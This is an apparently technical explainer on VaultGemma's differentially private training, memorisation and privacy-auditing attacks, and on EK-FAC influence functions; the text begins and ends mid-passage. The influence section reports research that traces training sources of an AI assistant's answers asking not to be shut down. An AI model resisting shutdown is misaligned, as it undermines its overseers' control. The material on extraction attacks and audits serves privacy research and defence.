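| Updates | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |

Each chip held a full copy of the model and computed four explicit per-example gradients in parallel. This uses a lot of memory, since four gradients with a billion entries each take 16 GB in single precision. But explicit gradients handle VaultGemma's tied weights correctly, and each chip can clip its own examples exactly because no gradient spans several chips.

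The hardware provides 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 places per update. On average, 6,299 of them (1.2%) are empty, which agrees with Google's statement that padding takes up less than 2% of the batch. With Google's truncated Poisson subsampling, the batch size has a standard deviation of about 720, so a batch would overflow only if it were almost nine standard deviations above average. Truncation therefore adds only about 10⁻¹² to δ, or 1% of the published value.

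In total, the model processed 517,989 × 1,024 × 100,000 tokens, or about 53 trillion. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, so training used each sequence about four times on average, and the chance of a given sequence entering a given batch was about 1 in 24,500. A rough calculation with these values puts δ near 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at ε = 2, which is below the published limit and therefore consistent with it.

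Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 3.2 × 10²³ operations for VaultGemma. At the usually recommended 20 tokens per parameter, a non-private model of the same size would need 20 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 2,600 times fewer. The practical gap is smaller, because developers often train small models for much longer to improve them. Still, one non-private pass over the same 13 trillion tokens would have taken a quarter of the computation. At 20 tokens per parameter, the computation used for VaultGemma could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters.

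### Why private training favours large batches and small models

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the noise by the *noise-batch ratio*, the noise multiplier divided by the batch size (with C = 1), because a larger batch spreads the same noise over more examples. For VaultGemma this ratio is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

That is tiny for one parameter, but noise is added to a billion of them, so the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.614 × √10⁹, or 19,400. The sum of VaultGemma's clipped gradients could be about 518,000 long if they all pointed the same way, but in practice it is much shorter. With a batch of 1,024, the noise would be 19 times as long as the longest possible sum.

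Larger batches help only up to a point. They raise the probability that a given example takes part in an update, so the noise multiplier has to rise to keep the same ε. While that probability is very small, the multiplier hardly changes, and doubling the batch almost halves the noise-batch ratio. At larger batch sizes, the multiplier has to grow nearly as fast as the batch, and little benefit remains. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule that puts the turning point at roughly N√(ε/T), where N is the number of records and T the number of updates. Taken literally, the rule gives 57 million for VaultGemma, about a hundred times its actual batch, so computation limited Google's batch size long before the amount of data did.

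A smaller model leaves more computation for larger batches. Without privacy, there is less reason to make this trade, because a large batch is roughly interchangeable with many small ones, up to a limit. To find the best balance, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and interpolated between the results. With 10²² operations, the best private model had about 10⁸ parameters, compared with 10¹⁰ without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio was usually 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, a range that includes VaultGemma's ratio of 53,000.

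Extra computation also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levelled off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Lowering the loss further requires more data or a weaker guarantee.

All these experiments used batches of 1,024 and simulated larger ones by reducing the noise, so it was unclear how well the predictions would hold for a much larger model with real batches of half a million. Google refined the method for VaultGemma, and the model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

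### The cost in ability

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with benchmark names from Google's model card:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
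| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap is largest on TriviaQA, as one would expect when training limits how much a model learns from any single text. On ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma barely beats guessing among four answers. GPT-2's score there is inconsistent with its ARC-Easy score and may be an error. Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 is due to Gemma 3's newer architecture and training recipe rather than to privacy.

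In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which is larger but had the same training data. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, even though it was trained before the articles used for checking existed. The automatic checker agreed only moderately with human judges, but in a separate comparison the human judges also found more unsupported claims from models fine-tuned with privacy than from those fine-tuned without it.

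Nobody seems to have released a larger model pretrained with differential privacy since VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example in September 2026.

### What counts as one example

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Before training, Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A patient history of 10,000 tokens would therefore fill about ten sequences, each with its own guarantee. Google sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, and treated repeated sequences as separate units.

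The published guarantee still implies something about a fact that appears in k sequences. Let D₀ be the dataset without those sequences and Dₖ the dataset with all of them. Removing one sequence changes the probability of any outcome S by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Removing all k, one after another, gives

Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

With VaultGemma's values:

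| Sequences containing the fact | Factor | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 55 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 22,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose a model that never saw Alice's phone number would still produce it with a probability of one in a million. If the number occurs in one training sequence, the guarantee limits that probability to about 7 in a million. With five sequences the limit is 2.2%, and with seven it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of this outcome. From 13 sequences on, the added term alone exceeds 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit the probability of any outcome.

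These are upper limits, and the real risk can be far lower. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give a formula that uses the training settings directly. Let

r = T × ln(1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

where q is the sampling probability and σ the noise multiplier. If the odds that a record was in the training data are even, an attacker can guess correctly with a probability of at most about ½ + ¼√r, as long as r is small. For VaultGemma, r is about 0.002, so the limit is 51%. The published ε of 2 would allow 88%.

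The two limits differ because a sequence takes part in only about four of the 100,000 updates, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. The noise usually hides the sequence almost completely, but ε = 2 also covers the extremely rare runs in which the noise happens to expose it. If a sequence is repeated in the training data, the attacker's advantage over guessing grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The limit is about 56% for five copies, and an attacker could be right well over half the time only with a few dozen.

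*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, explains the unit of privacy in similar terms. The model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Sinha and McKenna add that protection for each user would be a better choice where the developer knows which data belong to whom.

### Memorisation tests

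Google also tested whether VaultGemma reproduces its training data. Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens, counting exact matches and near matches, in which at most 10% of the text differed. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind, while every non-private Gemma model in the comparison produced some.

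Finding no memorisation in a million samples puts the memorisation rate below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. The training data would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so even if the sample was representative, the model could have memorised text from up to 38,000 of them.

In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, criticised the choice of samples. Models mostly memorise text that they see many times, and a random sample contains little of it. They instead used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and whose first half has only one continuation there. The table gives the percentage that each model completed exactly:

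| Model | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6 | – |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages exactly, including the second half of a long hexadecimal code that no model could guess. Diwan and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the passages are frequent. The researchers had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not count the copies, but a passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur hundreds of times in VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens.

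Diwan and colleagues conclude that private training reduced memorisation by about 30%. The comparison is too rough to support a precise figure, since Gemma 2 2B is about twice the size of VaultGemma and Llama had different training data. The team also asked VaultGemma for contact details 200 times, using common first names, and twice got information that matched a real person. They do not count these matches as evidence of memorisation because they could not check whether the details were in the training data.

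The noise added during private training affects how often a model must see a fact before learning it. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes over the data. At ε = 13 or below, the model did not learn even the facts that appeared 60 times per pass. Their dataset was small, and small datasets need much more noise relative to the batch, so this threshold would not apply to VaultGemma.

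### Auditing a guarantee by attacking the model

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, but the limit holds only if the program does what the proof assumes. A *privacy audit* finds a lower limit on ε by attacking trained models. If the lower limit is above the claimed ε, the proof, the code or the accounting contains a mistake.

The simplest audit trains many models with a chosen example in the data, and many without it. An attacker then guesses which models saw the example. Let TPR be the share of models with the example that the attacker identifies correctly, and FPR the share of the other models that the attacker wrongly flags. Differential privacy requires

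(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε

so a high ratio shows that ε must be large.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this method on a program that trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21. They created a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in its corner, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had seen the digit if the model's loss on it was below 2.64. This rule flagged 4,922 of the models that had seen the digit and 174 of those that had not, a ratio of 28. At ε = 0.21, the ratio could be at most 1.23. After making a very cautious allowance for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79.

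The program handled per-example gradients incorrectly. It averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 before clipping, which divided each example's gradient by 4,096. One example's clipped gradient could still have the full maximum length, but the program calculated the noise as if the maximum were 4,096 times smaller. With so little noise, the true ε was probably far above the audit's figure of 2.79, which reflects only the leakage its attack could detect.

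Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight GPU hours, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. They also suggest a check that needs no extra training. If one example can change the batch gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B examples can't be longer than B × s, and the faulty program's gradients exceeded this limit. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes similar checks inside privacy software during development, because tests that check only inputs and outputs don't work well on long chains of components.

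### Audits from a single training run

Training VaultGemma a thousand times to audit it would be impractical, but Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit a model with one training run. The auditor prepares many test examples, called *canaries*, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses the result of each flip and may skip the uncertain ones. If δ is negligible, the expected share of correct guesses is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 88% for ε = 2. An auditor who gets 900 of 1,000 guesses right can conclude, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least about 2.0.

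The method is valid, but its lower bound is often well below the true ε. In the original experiments, it found ε ≥ 1.8 for a run with a proven upper bound of 4. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, explain why even a perfect attacker may not reach the true ε. Only a few examples may be badly exposed, the single run may not produce one of the most revealing outputs, and the canaries' effects can mask one another. They illustrate the masking with an algorithm that reveals only whether the number of secret bits equal to 1 is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other bits can work out the last one, but an auditor who has to guess them all learns nothing about any single bit. Keinan and colleagues find that this interference is the main obstacle for DP-SGD.

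Newer methods lose less information. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, measure how strongly the noisy updates point in each canary's direction over the whole run. Instead of turning each score into a yes-or-no guess, they fit one normal distribution to the scores of included canaries and another to the rest, and calculate ε from the difference. They also planted three errors in a program with a claimed ε of 8 and compared their method with those of Steinke and colleagues (2023) and Mahloujifar and colleagues (2025):

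| Program | True ε | 2023 method | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the clipping threshold | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many updates as accounted for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate accounted for | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit exposes an error only if its result is above 8. The 2023 method missed all three errors, the 2025 method caught two, and the 2026 method caught all three. The 2026 method's stronger result depends on the scores following a normal distribution, and in this experiment they followed one closely. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports results close to the proved limits for several private algorithms.

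These close results require strong access. The auditor in the 2026 method sees every noisy gradient and uses artificial canaries that each affect a single parameter. Audits with weaker access detect much less privacy loss. The lower limits in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) were mostly below 0.5, even with canaries designed to be easy to detect. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) audited GPT-2 after private fine-tuning on emails at ε = 4 and 8. The results were mostly above 1 when all the weights were trainable, but not always with LoRA.

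Training many models gives tighter limits. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reached a limit of about 0.75 for a proved ε of 1. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, audits have come within about 30% of the proved value under a range of assumptions about the attacker. The same paper also shows that a low audit result proves little. Adding a filter to DP-SGD that removes examples resembling canaries leaves the proved ε unchanged, but standard audits then return values near zero. Either the filtered training leaks less than the proof allows, or the audits miss some of the leakage.

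Even the 2026 method would find almost nothing in a correct run with VaultGemma's settings. In the test with ε = 8, an included canary took part in about 205 updates, each of which raised its score by at most 1, while the noise in the total had a standard deviation of 131. With VaultGemma's settings, a canary's score would rise by about 4, and the noise would have a standard deviation of 194. The audit could still catch a gross error, such as noise too small by a factor of the batch size, but it could not confirm that ε is 2. Google's report describes no such audit, and outsiders cannot run one now because the auditor has to insert the canaries before training.

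### Extraction, copying and harmful behaviour

If the proof and the code are correct, VaultGemma's guarantee makes it very unlikely that anyone can extract a private detail that appears in only one training sequence. The guarantee does not cover the tokenizer, which Google built without differential privacy, or anything that users later type into the model.

The guarantee covers even less if a developer fine-tunes an ordinary model with DP-SGD. It then applies only to the fine-tuning data, and the model may still reveal its pretraining data. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked such models in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* and found that fine-tuning data leaked more when it resembled the pretraining data. At ε = 8, their strongest attack ranked a training example above an unused one 78% of the time for similar data and 73% for dissimilar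 data.

The results at ε = 0.1 warrant caution. The attack succeeded 61 to 64% of the time, but a correct guarantee allows at most about 55% if examples are randomly assigned to training. Either the test or the private training therefore probably had a flaw.

The works that people most want to protect from copying are often widely quoted. A model can recite a famous poem without violating a guarantee for single sequences, because the poem appears in many of them. A novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 130 sequences even if the dataset contains it only once. The guarantee limits how well the model can learn the wording of any one page, but it doesn't usefully limit what the model learns from the whole book, such as its plot, characters and style.

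Harmful behaviour usually has many sources in the training data, so private training does little to prevent it. If thousands of web pages contain the same insult or false claim, the model can learn it. Google's model card for VaultGemma lists bias, misinformation and harmful content among the risks. The guarantee offers some protection against deliberate sabotage. If an attacker plants one malicious sequence, the probability of any given bad outcome rises by at most a factor of 7.4, plus δ. But an attacker who can plant one sequence can usually plant hundreds, and the published guarantee gives no protection against more than a dozen.

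## Computing influence scores with EK-FAC

When a model trained without privacy limits behaves badly, influence functions can help to find the training examples responsible. The influence of an example z on a query f, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, is

I(z) = −vᵀ∇L(z, θ), where v = H⁻¹∇f(θ)

The formula involves two separate computations. Computing v requires the inverse of the curvature matrix H, which has a row and a column for every parameter, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. EK-FAC replaces H with an approximation that needs to be fitted and inverted only once per model, after which computing v for each new query takes little compute. The second computation is the per-example gradient ∇L(z, θ) for every candidate training example. The compute this takes grows with the number of candidates, and a better approximation of H does not reduce it.

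### From the Hessian to the Gauss–Newton matrix

The Hessian H is unsuitable for this purpose even when it is small enough to invert. Suppose a toy network outputs the product ab of its two weights, with a target of 1 and a loss of (ab − 1)²/2, and training stopped early at a = b = 0.5, where the output is 0.25. The Hessian then has rows (0.25, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.25), and the curvature is −0.25 in the direction where both weights rise equally. The influence formula divides by this curvature, so for an example that pushes both weights up, it wrongly predicts that counting the example more heavily would push them down.

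The Hessian is the sum of two parts, one from how the loss curves as the output changes and the other from how the output curves as the weights change. The *Gauss–Newton matrix* keeps only the first part, which in the toy network has rows (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its curvature is never negative if the loss is convex in the network's outputs, which is true of the usual loss for language models.

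Dropping the second part treats the output as a linear function of the weights. Grosse and colleagues point out that the resulting scores cannot represent learning in which several weight matrices must change together in a non-linear way. Their example is the formation of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

For a language model, a program can estimate the Gauss–Newton matrix from gradients alone, by averaging the product of each example's gradient with itself. It must compute these gradients with next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. Using the actual next tokens from the training data is an easy mistake, and it gives a different matrix with worse properties. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, warn that such methods come in many variants and are hard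 to test. They provide test cases for checking an implementation.

### Damping

The Gauss–Newton matrix can still have directions with no curvature. In the toy network, raising a and lowering b by the same small amount leaves the product unchanged to first order, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Damping prevents this by adding the constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

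Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. The toy network has curvatures of 0.5 and 0, so λ would be 0.025, and the formula would divide by 0.525 and 0.025. Damping treats all directions whose curvature is far below λ as having a curvature of about λ, so it discards the differences between them. With a very large λ, examples rank the same as they would by plain inner products of gradients, which ignore curvature. Different values of λ can therefore produce different rankings from the same model and data.

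### One block per layer

The next step treats the layers as independent by setting every entry of the matrix to zero unless it relates two weights in the same layer. This discards information about how changes in different layers reinforce or cancel each other. If a and b are in different layers, the toy matrix keeps only the entry of 0.25 for each weight, and it no longer shows that changing them in opposite directions has almost no effect.

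In return, the program can handle each layer separately, and the influence score becomes a sum of one term per layer. But even one layer's block is far too large to store. The layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up about 1.1 petabytes in single precision.

### K-FAC

*Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or K-FAC, replaces each block with two small matrices. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, developed it to speed up training. It uses the fact that for one token, a linear layer's gradient is the outer product gxᵀ, where x is the input and g the output gradient. The entry of the block for weights (i, j) and (k, l) is therefore the average of gᵢxⱼgₖxₗ, and K-FAC approximates it as

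average of gᵢgₖ × average of xⱼxₗ

This approximation would be exact if the inputs x and output gradients g were statistically independent. It requires only the average of xxᵀ, a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix P, and the average of ggᵀ, an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix R. (Most papers call them A and S.) Together they have 71 million entries.

The approximate block is the Kronecker product of P and R, which contains every product of an entry of P and an entry of R. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so the program doesn't need to build the block. The program arranges the query's gradient for the layer as an 8,192 × 2,048 matrix V and, leaving out damping, computes R⁻¹VP⁻¹.

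The independence assumption can be badly wrong. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and receives two equally common kinds of token. The first kind has input (2, 0) and output gradient (2, 0), and the second has (0, 1) for both. P and R are then both diagonal, with entries 2 and 0.5. K-FAC multiplies these entries and assigns the four weights curvatures of 4, 1, 1 and 0.25, but the true values are 8, 0, 0 and 0.5. The two middle weights always have zero gradient, because each connects an input to an output whose gradient is zero whenever that input is nonzero. K-FAC gives them positive curvature because it averages over inputs and output gradients separately.

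### EK-FAC

*Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC*, or EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along them. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, introduced it, also for training. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the eigenvectors of P and R. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from each matrix, defines a direction in the space of the layer's weights, so there are 16.8 million directions.
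2. For each direction, square the component of each example's gradient and average over examples. These averages replace K-FAC's products of eigenvalues.
3. For a query, express its gradient in these directions, divide each component by the measured curvature plus λ, and convert the result back.

In the example with four weights, the second step finds the true values 8, 0, 0 and 0.5. In general, EK-FAC still ignores correlations between different directions. George and colleagues prove that, for the given directions, its curvatures minimize the sum of squared errors over the matrix entries, so EK-FAC is never further from the true block than K-FAC by this measure. They add that this does not guarantee a better approximation of the inverse, which influence scores depend on.

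The correction is especially useful for text because an example's gradient is a sum over its tokens. For 512 tokens, the mean square of this sum is 512 times that of a single token if the tokens' contributions are independent and average to zero, and 512² times if the contributions are identical. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammar may be close to the first case and directions related to a text's topic closer to the second. They compute P and R as if tokens were independent, then measure the curvatures with the full gradient of each sequence. Ordinary matrix products over a whole batch are enough to compute P and R, but the curvatures need per-example gradients because the squaring comes before the averaging.

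For the large layer, the sizes are:

| Stored object | Entries | Single precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 PB |
| P (inputs) | 4.2 million | 17 MB |
| R (output gradients) | 67.1 million | 268 MB |
| Corrected curvatures | 16.8 million | 67 MB |

EK-FAC reduces the storage by a factor of about three million, but it still needs 5.25 times as much memory as the layer's weights. Grosse and colleagues also split P and R into two blocks each for their largest model and ignored the entries between blocks. For this layer, the same split would reduce the memory needed to about 3.1 times that of the weights. In a test on a smaller model, such splitting changed the scores only slightly.

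After the fit, each query needs about 340 billion multiplications for this layer, roughly as many as the forward and backward passes of 13 training sequences of 512 tokens. This is negligible in a search over millions of sequences.

### Slower solvers that need no factorisation

Before EK-FAC, researchers usually computed v with an iterative method such as LiSSA, which Grosse and colleagues used for comparison. Such a method needs only products of the curvature matrix with a vector, which a program can compute without storing the matrix. The same idea can divide 1 by 0.1 without division, by starting with r = 1 and repeatedly replacing r with 1 + 0.9r. The values 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on approach 10 and are within 1% of it after 43 steps. Dividing by 0.001 in the same way takes about 4,600 steps.

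A neural network has directions of very high and very low curvature. LiSSA has to scale the matrix so that the iteration does not diverge in the highest-curvature directions, which slows convergence in the low-curvature ones. It may need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query. Stopping early has the same effect as extra damping.

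Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LiSSA on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. The two methods were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than plain inner products of gradients. For ten queries, EK-FAC took at most a tenth as long as LiSSA, even including the time to fit EK-FAC. The researchers measured accuracy against a quantity called the proximal Bregman response function, so the result is weak evidence of how well either method predicts the effect of retraining.

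LiSSA has an advantage over EK-FAC because more steps bring it closer to the exact answer, while more computation cannot remove the error from EK-FAC's assumptions. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combine the two methods in ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to even out the curvature before iterating, so a few hundred steps per query are enough. In their retraining tests, the more accurate inverse gave better scores, with the largest gain for a convolutional network.

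### The 2023 demonstration on models of up to 52 billion parameters

Until 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. A typical query was the log-probability of an answer in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. A larger, fine-tuned model wrote these answers, but the influence scores came from smaller models that had only been pretrained. The scores therefore show which training examples might have enabled a model to produce such an answer, but do not explain why the assistant produced it.

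They scored only the weights in the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately and contain most of a transformer's parameters. Holding the attention weights and embeddings fixed probably hid some influence, but this was still better than the common shortcut of scoring only the last layer, because influence was spread about evenly over the layers. EK-FAC could also have covered attention, which uses linear layers too. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies it to the weights of individual attention heads, treating a head's query and key matrices as one block to capture the correlations between them.

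Because v took so little compute, nearly all the remaining computation went into the gradients of the training sequences. These do not depend on the query, so Grosse and colleagues computed each gradient once and took its inner product with the v of many queries. Storing many v's takes a lot of memory, since each has as many entries as the model has scored weights. They therefore compressed each layer's part of v into a matrix of rank 32, which is a sum of 32 outer products. For the large layer, this takes 0.33 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. In a test on the 52-billion-parameter model, the compression caused negligible error, and hundreds of queries fitted in memory.

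The scan covered at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, it took 1.6 × 10²¹ operations for the largest model. This total is the same however many queries share the scan. If the model had been trained on a trillion tokens, the scan would have covered 0.5% of them.

For the shutdown query, the top sequence for the largest model was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a ship's crew talk to their computer, Hal, shortly before leaving it behind. The second described a man near death in a desert. The smallest model's top sequences only shared phrases with the query, such as "continue existing".

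A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by 2.7. In the eight queries whose distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1, a rise of about 11%. These effects are small because a long answer has a tiny probability to begin with. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the answers depended on many sequences rather than a handful.

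Some high scores may be errors. Sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query, and Grosse and colleagues left most of them out of their examples. They could not tell whether these scores came from approximation error or from real but obscure effects.

### What candidate filtering leaves out

Grosse and colleagues also tried a search that took much less computation because it computed gradients only for promising sequences. They first filtered the training data with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. They then computed influence scores for the top 10,000 sequences. They estimated that, for most queries, a random scan would need about 5 million sequences to find ten that scored as high as the filter's top ten. The filter therefore reduced the number of gradients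 needed by a factor of about 500.

Filtering saves computation but can discard influential sequences. The text about the man in the desert shares few words with a conversation about shutting down an AI, so a filter based on shared words could easily discard it. When Grosse and colleagues filtered the data for this query, the top result was a comic dialogue between the parts of a chronically ill body. Filtering also makes queries hard to compare, because their influential sequences may differ due to what the model learned or just because the queries use different words.

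A filtered search therefore cannot show that an example had no influence, because the filter rejects sequences based only on their wording, and rejected sequences never receive a score. The search also cannot show that a behaviour has no strong source in the data, because the filter may have removed every such source before any gradients were computed.

A random scan can limit how common high-scoring sequences are likely to be, but it can't rule them out. If none of 10 million random sequences scores above some level, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3 in 10 million sequences in the corpus do. A corpus of a trillion tokens has about 2 billion sequences of this length, so nearly 600 could still score above that level. *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares influence methods on smaller, GPT-2-style models, has the same problem. It scores only a subsample of the training data and acknowledges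 that the missing data might change its results. For a question about one particular document, it is better to compute that document's gradient and score it directly.

### What the score estimates

A sequence's low score does not mean that the model would have turned out the same without it. Under the assumptions of the original derivation, the score predicts the effect of removing an example and retraining, but neural networks violate those assumptions. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the score instead estimates what they called the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF).

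Let θ₀ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged. The PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ D(θ, i) + w L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

D(θ, i) measures how far the prediction for training example i has moved from the trained model's prediction. The second term gives example z an extra weight w, or removes weight if w is negative. The third term, with damping constant λ, keeps the parameters close to θ₀. When w = 0, the minimum is at θ₀, where the first and third terms are both zero. At w = 0, the minimizing parameters change with w at a rate of exactly −M⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀), where M is the Gauss–Newton matrix plus λ times the identity.

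The toy network shows why the Gauss–Newton matrix is correct here. Its trained output was 0.25, so D is (ab − 0.25)²/2, with the model's own output replacing the target of 1. The second part of the Hessian is proportional to the difference between output and target, which is now zero, so dropping that part doesn't change the Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026) accordingly describes the damped score as an exact answer about the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance.

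Removing an example and retraining differs from the PBRF in several ways. Retraining starts from random parameters and may reach a different minimum, whereas the PBRF starts from the trained model. The PBRF also has a damping term that holds the parameters near their current values, which retraining lacks. And if the original training stopped early, further training continues to fit all the other examples, which can change the model more than the removal does. Bae and colleagues measured these differences along with two errors in estimating the PBRF, one from the linear approximation and one from the imperfect solver, and found that the differences accounted for most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining.

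They also removed single examples from networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared the actual change in test loss with the influence estimate. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from θ₀ | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
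| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The individual numbers are imprecise because the training was repeated with only 20 different removals, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large to be chance. The estimates did match retraining for logistic regression, which satisfies the original assumptions. The linear approximation also became much less accurate as more examples were removed at once.

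An influence score therefore describes how the finished model would respond to a small change in an example's weight if its other predictions stayed nearly the same. It can miss an example that mattered early in training, for instance by helping to form an internal circuit that many later examples reinforced. Grosse and colleagues found that sequences mentioning George Washington before the phrase "first President" had almost no influence on a query with the opposite order, but they note that a model might still learn to generalise across word order through changes too large for influence functions to capture.

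In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four open-weight models by influence on abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no answer. They took the top and bottom 2.5% of examples, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained the models. The effects were weak and unstable, and some were the opposite of what the ranking predicted. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed abstention strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did. The ranking had found examples with some bearing on abstention, but it did not predict the effect of deleting them.

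### Bayesian influence functions

The *Bayesian influence function*, or BIF, avoids inverting any curvature matrix. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, look at many slightly different versions of the trained model and check whether the loss on a training example and the loss on the query rise and fall together:

BIF(z, f) = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

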